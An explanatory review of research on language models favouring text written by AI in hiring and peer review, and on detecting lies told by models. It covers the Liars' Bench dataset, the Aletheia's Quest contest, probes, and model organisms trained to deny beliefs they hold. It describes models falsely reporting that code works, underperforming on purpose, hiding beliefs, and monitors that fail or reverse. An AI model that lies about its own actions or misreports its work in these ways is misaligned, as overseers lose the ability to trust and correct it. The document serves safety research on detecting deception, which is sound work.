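The authors partly conceded the point about identity. They called identity a useful way to frame the experiment and accepted that the models may be reacting to an "AI style" that makes the item itself seem better through a halo effect. They argued that this would still be a mistake, since an advertisement's style is not evidence about the product, and that it would harm people just as much. The dispute over identity therefore matters more for finding the cause than for judging the consequences.

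### From choices to economic harm

The authors describe two futures in which the bias could cause harm. In one, companies and institutions use AI assistants to sort through applications, offers and papers. People who can't or won't use a good model to write theirs lose out, and everyone else pays a "gate tax", the authors' term for the price of access to such a model. In the second, more speculative one, AI agents trade on their own behalf, have exclusive access to the best models, and increasingly deal with one another. Small disadvantages could add up, for instance if people who lose opportunities find it harder to raise capital.

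*AI-AI Bias* acknowledges a classic reply by the economist Gary Becker, who showed that perfect competition should eventually cancel out the effect of biased employers. But it also cites later economic models in which markets work less smoothly and discrimination persists.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from forced choices to real ones. The selectors chose between two descriptions of the same product, so they could base their decision only on the descriptions. Real products also differ in price and quality, and a preference for text written by language models may have little effect when those differences are present.

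Research on hiring gives some idea of how much remains. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. The largest advantage any writer had over the average was 0.45 points when evaluators saw only the letter, and 0.12 points when they also saw the candidate's CV. In the worst pairing of writers, about two of 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones. The two small models that applicants could run for free on a laptop ranked lowest, which supports the idea of a gate tax. But models wrote all the letters, so the study can't show how human writers would have fared.

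Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had models produce new versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Telling models to ignore a résumé's origin, or letting several models vote, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. The harm and the remedies are both plausible, but the study didn't test either in real hiring decisions.

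Data from real peer review are less alarming. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who used AI gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. The apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers controlled for paper quality. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

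These reviewers were people using AI, and people may correct a model's leanings. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), where models reviewed papers without people, model-written papers won 66% of comparisons and human-written ones 26%. That result could reflect a difference in quality rather than bias. The harm that Laurito and his co-authors predict is most likely where a model decides without a person and has little information besides the text.

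### Newer models

The five models in the PNAS study are now old. The nearest thing to a replication is *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine small models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The researchers matched human and model-written summaries for length and counted a preference only if it held whichever summary came first. The models rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest had a stronger preference for model-written summaries when the wording overlapped less with the human version. This was true even of summaries written by a model with only 1 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues had no human judges, so the model-written summaries may simply have been better.

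Research on search suggests that the preference comes from training and is not inevitable. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that models that match queries to documents consistently came to favour AI-written documents when trained on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search data. Training on NQ320K, another human-written collection, moved them towards human-written documents. The researchers could not explain the difference, and search models work differently from assistants, so the same may not hold for the selectors in the PNAS study.

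It is also unclear whether newer models favour their own writing. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 preferred résumés it had written to those written by two other models, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own. Żatuchin cites a 2026 comparison of 20 models on texts of equal quality, in which eight models favoured their own texts and nine were biased against them.

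Current models recognise AI-written text far better than older ones did. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, could tell human from AI prose with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The older selectors probably reacted to style without reliably identifying its source. A current model can often identify the source, so it could favour its own company's text or follow an instruction to disregard authorship, and the 2025 data can't show whether it does either. None of these studies repeats the comparison with human judges on the leading models of 2026.

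## Measuring whether lies by language models can be detected

If a probe can find what a model represents as true, researchers could compare that with the model's output and flag any mismatch as a lie. Laurito's recent research with Cadenza Labs tests how well lie detectors work, including detectors that don't use the model's internals.

### What counts as a lie

Cadenza Labs adopted a definition that the philosopher Don Fallis published in 2009, under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, even if the statement is true. A model that names the wrong capital because it learned the wrong one is mistaken rather than lying, and a detector that flagged it would only be checking facts.

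The call for proposals for Cadenza Labs' 2026 contest, *Red Team*, gives the example of a model that writes "I fixed the code, it runs now" after seeing the tests fail. The failed tests are in the conversation, so the model has clear evidence against its claim. If it had never seen the results, the same sentence could be an honest mistake.

In other cases, researchers have to find out what the model believes. They ask it about the same matter in settings without pressure to lie, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If it contradicts that answer under pressure, they label the contradicting statement a lie.

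EleutherAI (2026), in an account of competing in the contest, objects that this definition leaves out the intention to mislead. In one response that counts as a lie, the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer for the purpose of the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg, which would fool nobody. The objection matters in practice because a detector could score well on such examples by detecting the announcement, which would not help it catch a model that was really trying to mislead someone.

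### Liars' Bench

In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar, Laurito, Sharan Maiya and Samuel Marks used the definition to build a test set, Liars' Bench. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 labelled lies and honest responses generated by four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The test set sorts lies by what they are about and why the model tells them. A lie can be about the world, such as a false trivia answer, or about the model itself, including its abilities and past actions. The model may lie because something in the conversation encourages it, such as an instruction or a role to play, or because of a tendency from its training. The false report about the code concerns the model's own actions, so no reference work could expose it. A detector that checks facts would miss it unless it also considered the test results.

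Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that detectors failed to generalise across the types of lie in the Liars' Bench test set. Laurito and Kretschmar presented the test set in February 2026 to about 25 researchers at a San Francisco workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports near-unanimous support for requiring researchers to explain how they know that a model is lying. Twelve of the 15 participants who voted on the question also considered it essential to document how a detector performs on new kinds of data.

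### The design of Aletheia's Quest

Laurito was co-scientific lead of Aletheia's Quest, a summer 2026 contest that applied both principles. Cadenza Labs organised it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers run large models remotely and inspect their activations. Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the contest.

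Nine teams built the datasets in advance, and separate teams built the detectors. The organisers kept the test data hidden, so nobody could tailor a detector to it. The call for proposals offered each dataset team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for delivering the agreed work. Excluding computing money, the nine teams could have received $225,000 in total, over four times the $50,000 prize pool for detectors, which suggests that good test data was scarcer than good detectors.

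The contest asked which methods work best and how much access to a model's internals adds. It therefore had two tracks:

- **Black-box:** Detectors could read the conversation, put further questions to the suspect model, and consult a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a trusted judge.
- **White-box:** Detectors could do all of this and also read the suspect model's activations and the probabilities it gave to possible outputs.

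The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles, from terse to comical. Detectors ran without internet access for at most 30 minutes on a dataset of 400 conversations.

### How AUROC works

The final ranking used each detector's average AUROC across the hidden datasets. AUROC here is the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer.

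Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. The lie scores higher in all except one, 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank honest answers above lies.

AUROC measures only the ranking. If this detector flagged only scores above 0.95, it would catch none of the three lies, but its AUROC would still be 0.83. A detector with a high AUROC can separate lies from honest answers, but anyone using it still has to find a threshold that works. Balanced accuracy takes the threshold into account by averaging the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, which here gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The contest's public leaderboard used balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC.

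### Results on the validation data

During the contest, teams could test their detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The scores below are average AUROCs over the three model families. They come from EleutherAI, which had an interest in the outcome as a competitor and had worked with the Cadenza team in 2023.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline judge (black-box) | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
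| Organisers' best baseline probe (white-box) | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's black-box entry | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge was close to perfect on Iris, but on Notus it scored between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on the model family. EleutherAI led the white-box leaderboard for about 30 of the contest's 31 days. On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook it in both tracks, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track.

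In EleutherAI's black-box entry, the judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims. Finally, it classified the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the two options in opposite orders, to cancel any bias toward the first option.

Access to internals added only about 0.02 to each leading team's score. This is weak evidence of how much internals can help, because EleutherAI's white-box entry was mostly its black-box entry with extra signals. For one signal, the team showed the suspect model its own conversation as if it were auditing someone else's, and measured how strongly it leaned towards calling the reply honest. The entry used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

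EleutherAI criticised the contest because Iris was so easy that it did not distinguish good detectors from better ones, participation was low, and teams had almost no contact with one another. Thirty teams signed up, but only three submitted anything in the first week, and 19 had by the end. EleutherAI's broadest criticism is that the contest did not cover deception by omission. An AI agent working on a long task could give a distorted report without making a false claim, and people may come to rely on such reports for important decisions. Hopkins and colleagues likewise note that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

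The organisers do not appear to have replied publicly. The criticism of Iris affects the final ranking less than the leaderboard, because the ranking depended on other datasets. The gap around omission comes from the definition of lying, so harder data of the same kind would not close it.

### Results on the hidden test data

The hidden data was harder than the validation data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared their detectors with the 30 published white-box entries on eight of the ten hidden datasets. The top entry averaged 0.868, about 0.10 below the best validation score. The winner of the white-box track scored suspect models' own judgements of their transcripts, which is closer to questioning a model than to reading its activations.

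The best entry on the easiest dataset reached 0.992, but no entry exceeded 0.610 on conversations from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players bluff about their roles. A discussion group at the FAR.AI workshop had recommended games of deception like this one as tests because it is clear who is lying.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a standard probe on pairs of honest and deceptive statements. It averaged 0.784, enough for fifth place. Their main detector, which needed no examples labelled as lies, averaged 0.657 and would have come sixteenth. On one dataset it scored 0.189, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Its average rose to 0.758 when the transcripts kept the models' written reasoning, which the contest's starter kit removed.

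The white-box scores are hard to interpret for two technical reasons. First, high scores can arise by chance. On a dataset about invented citations, with 30 lies among 176 statements, about one in forty random directions in activation space scored above 0.859, so the standard probe's 0.862 is little evidence that it had found anything related to lying. Second, the organisers corrected the starter kit on 22 July, four days before the deadline, and it is unclear whether the official readings from the Qwen models included their fine-tuning. If they did not, some white-box detectors used the internals of a model that had not been trained to lie.

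### When internals help

EleutherAI tested whether judge models that see only the conversation can tell when "I don't know" is a lie. The researchers used 120 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered either correctly five times out of five or wrongly five times out of five. They followed each question with the same denial of knowledge, so the judges could not rely on the wording of the reply. Three judge models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76.

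The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.82, whether Gemma could. When the researchers compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, it spotted the lies no better than chance. This helps explain why black-box detectors did so well on factual lies, and suggests they will do worse when the suspect knows much more than the judge. FAR.AI makes a similar argument for white-box methods, saying that black-box monitoring needs a trusted model at least as capable as the one it checks.

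*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which access to a model's internals clearly helped detection. The experiment prompted Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. As the model gave its wrong answers with more confidence, a black-box detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of a detector that read activations stayed near 0.95. But the black-box detector examined only the model's output probabilities, and a judge that could read the conversation and check the answer might have done better. The result also comes from a single experiment on one small model.

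A more basic weakness of linear probes is that their scores can reverse on new data. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one. This is worse than being uninformative, because a reversed probe would tend to label lies as honest and honest statements as lies, and its scores alone would not reveal the problem.

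### Whether detectors generalise

Training on more lies does not solve this problem. Hopkins and colleagues, working at MATS and Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The lies included false statements of fact, deliberate underperformance, and made-up explanations for an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

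AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie seen in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar types, barely better than prompting the model without any training. Transfer between types depended on surface resemblance. Training on false claims of being unable to read ASCII art helped to detect deliberately bad chess, since both involve feigned inability, but training on factual lies did not help to detect lies in role-play.

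Larger models needed no training to detect lies. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, and models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. This is consistent with the winning method in Aletheia's Quest. However, EleutherAI found that asking a model to judge its own conversation as someone else's was highly effective for Qwen 3.5 27B but did not carry over to Gemma or Nemotron.

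### Whether the test models believe what they deny

All these scores depend on the labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. Some models had probably given a different answer by chance, and a model playing a press officer may not hold its usual beliefs.

The problem is worse for model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, or it may have come to believe the claim. In *Did you lie?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that researchers often lack evidence that existing model organisms hold the beliefs they supposedly deny. This makes both positive and negative results from tests on these models hard to interpret.

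The team built 13 new models that state a hidden belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and then deny it in the answer. Some, for example, infer the user's gender but claim not to know it. The researchers also checked that the belief affected behaviour on tasks where the models were not asked about it. They then compared four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie.

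Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of the two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Only a judge that read the chain of thought remained accurate, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's result is partly an artefact, since they had selected models whose beliefs were visible in the chain of thought. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

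Better probes may recover some of the loss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of these model organisms, compared with 0.75 for the institute's best probe. The new probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. It reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the institute's probe reads one layer at a single token. However, the institute averaged its result over two base models and the newer study used only one of them, so the difference in scores doesn't show exactly how much the new probe's design helped.
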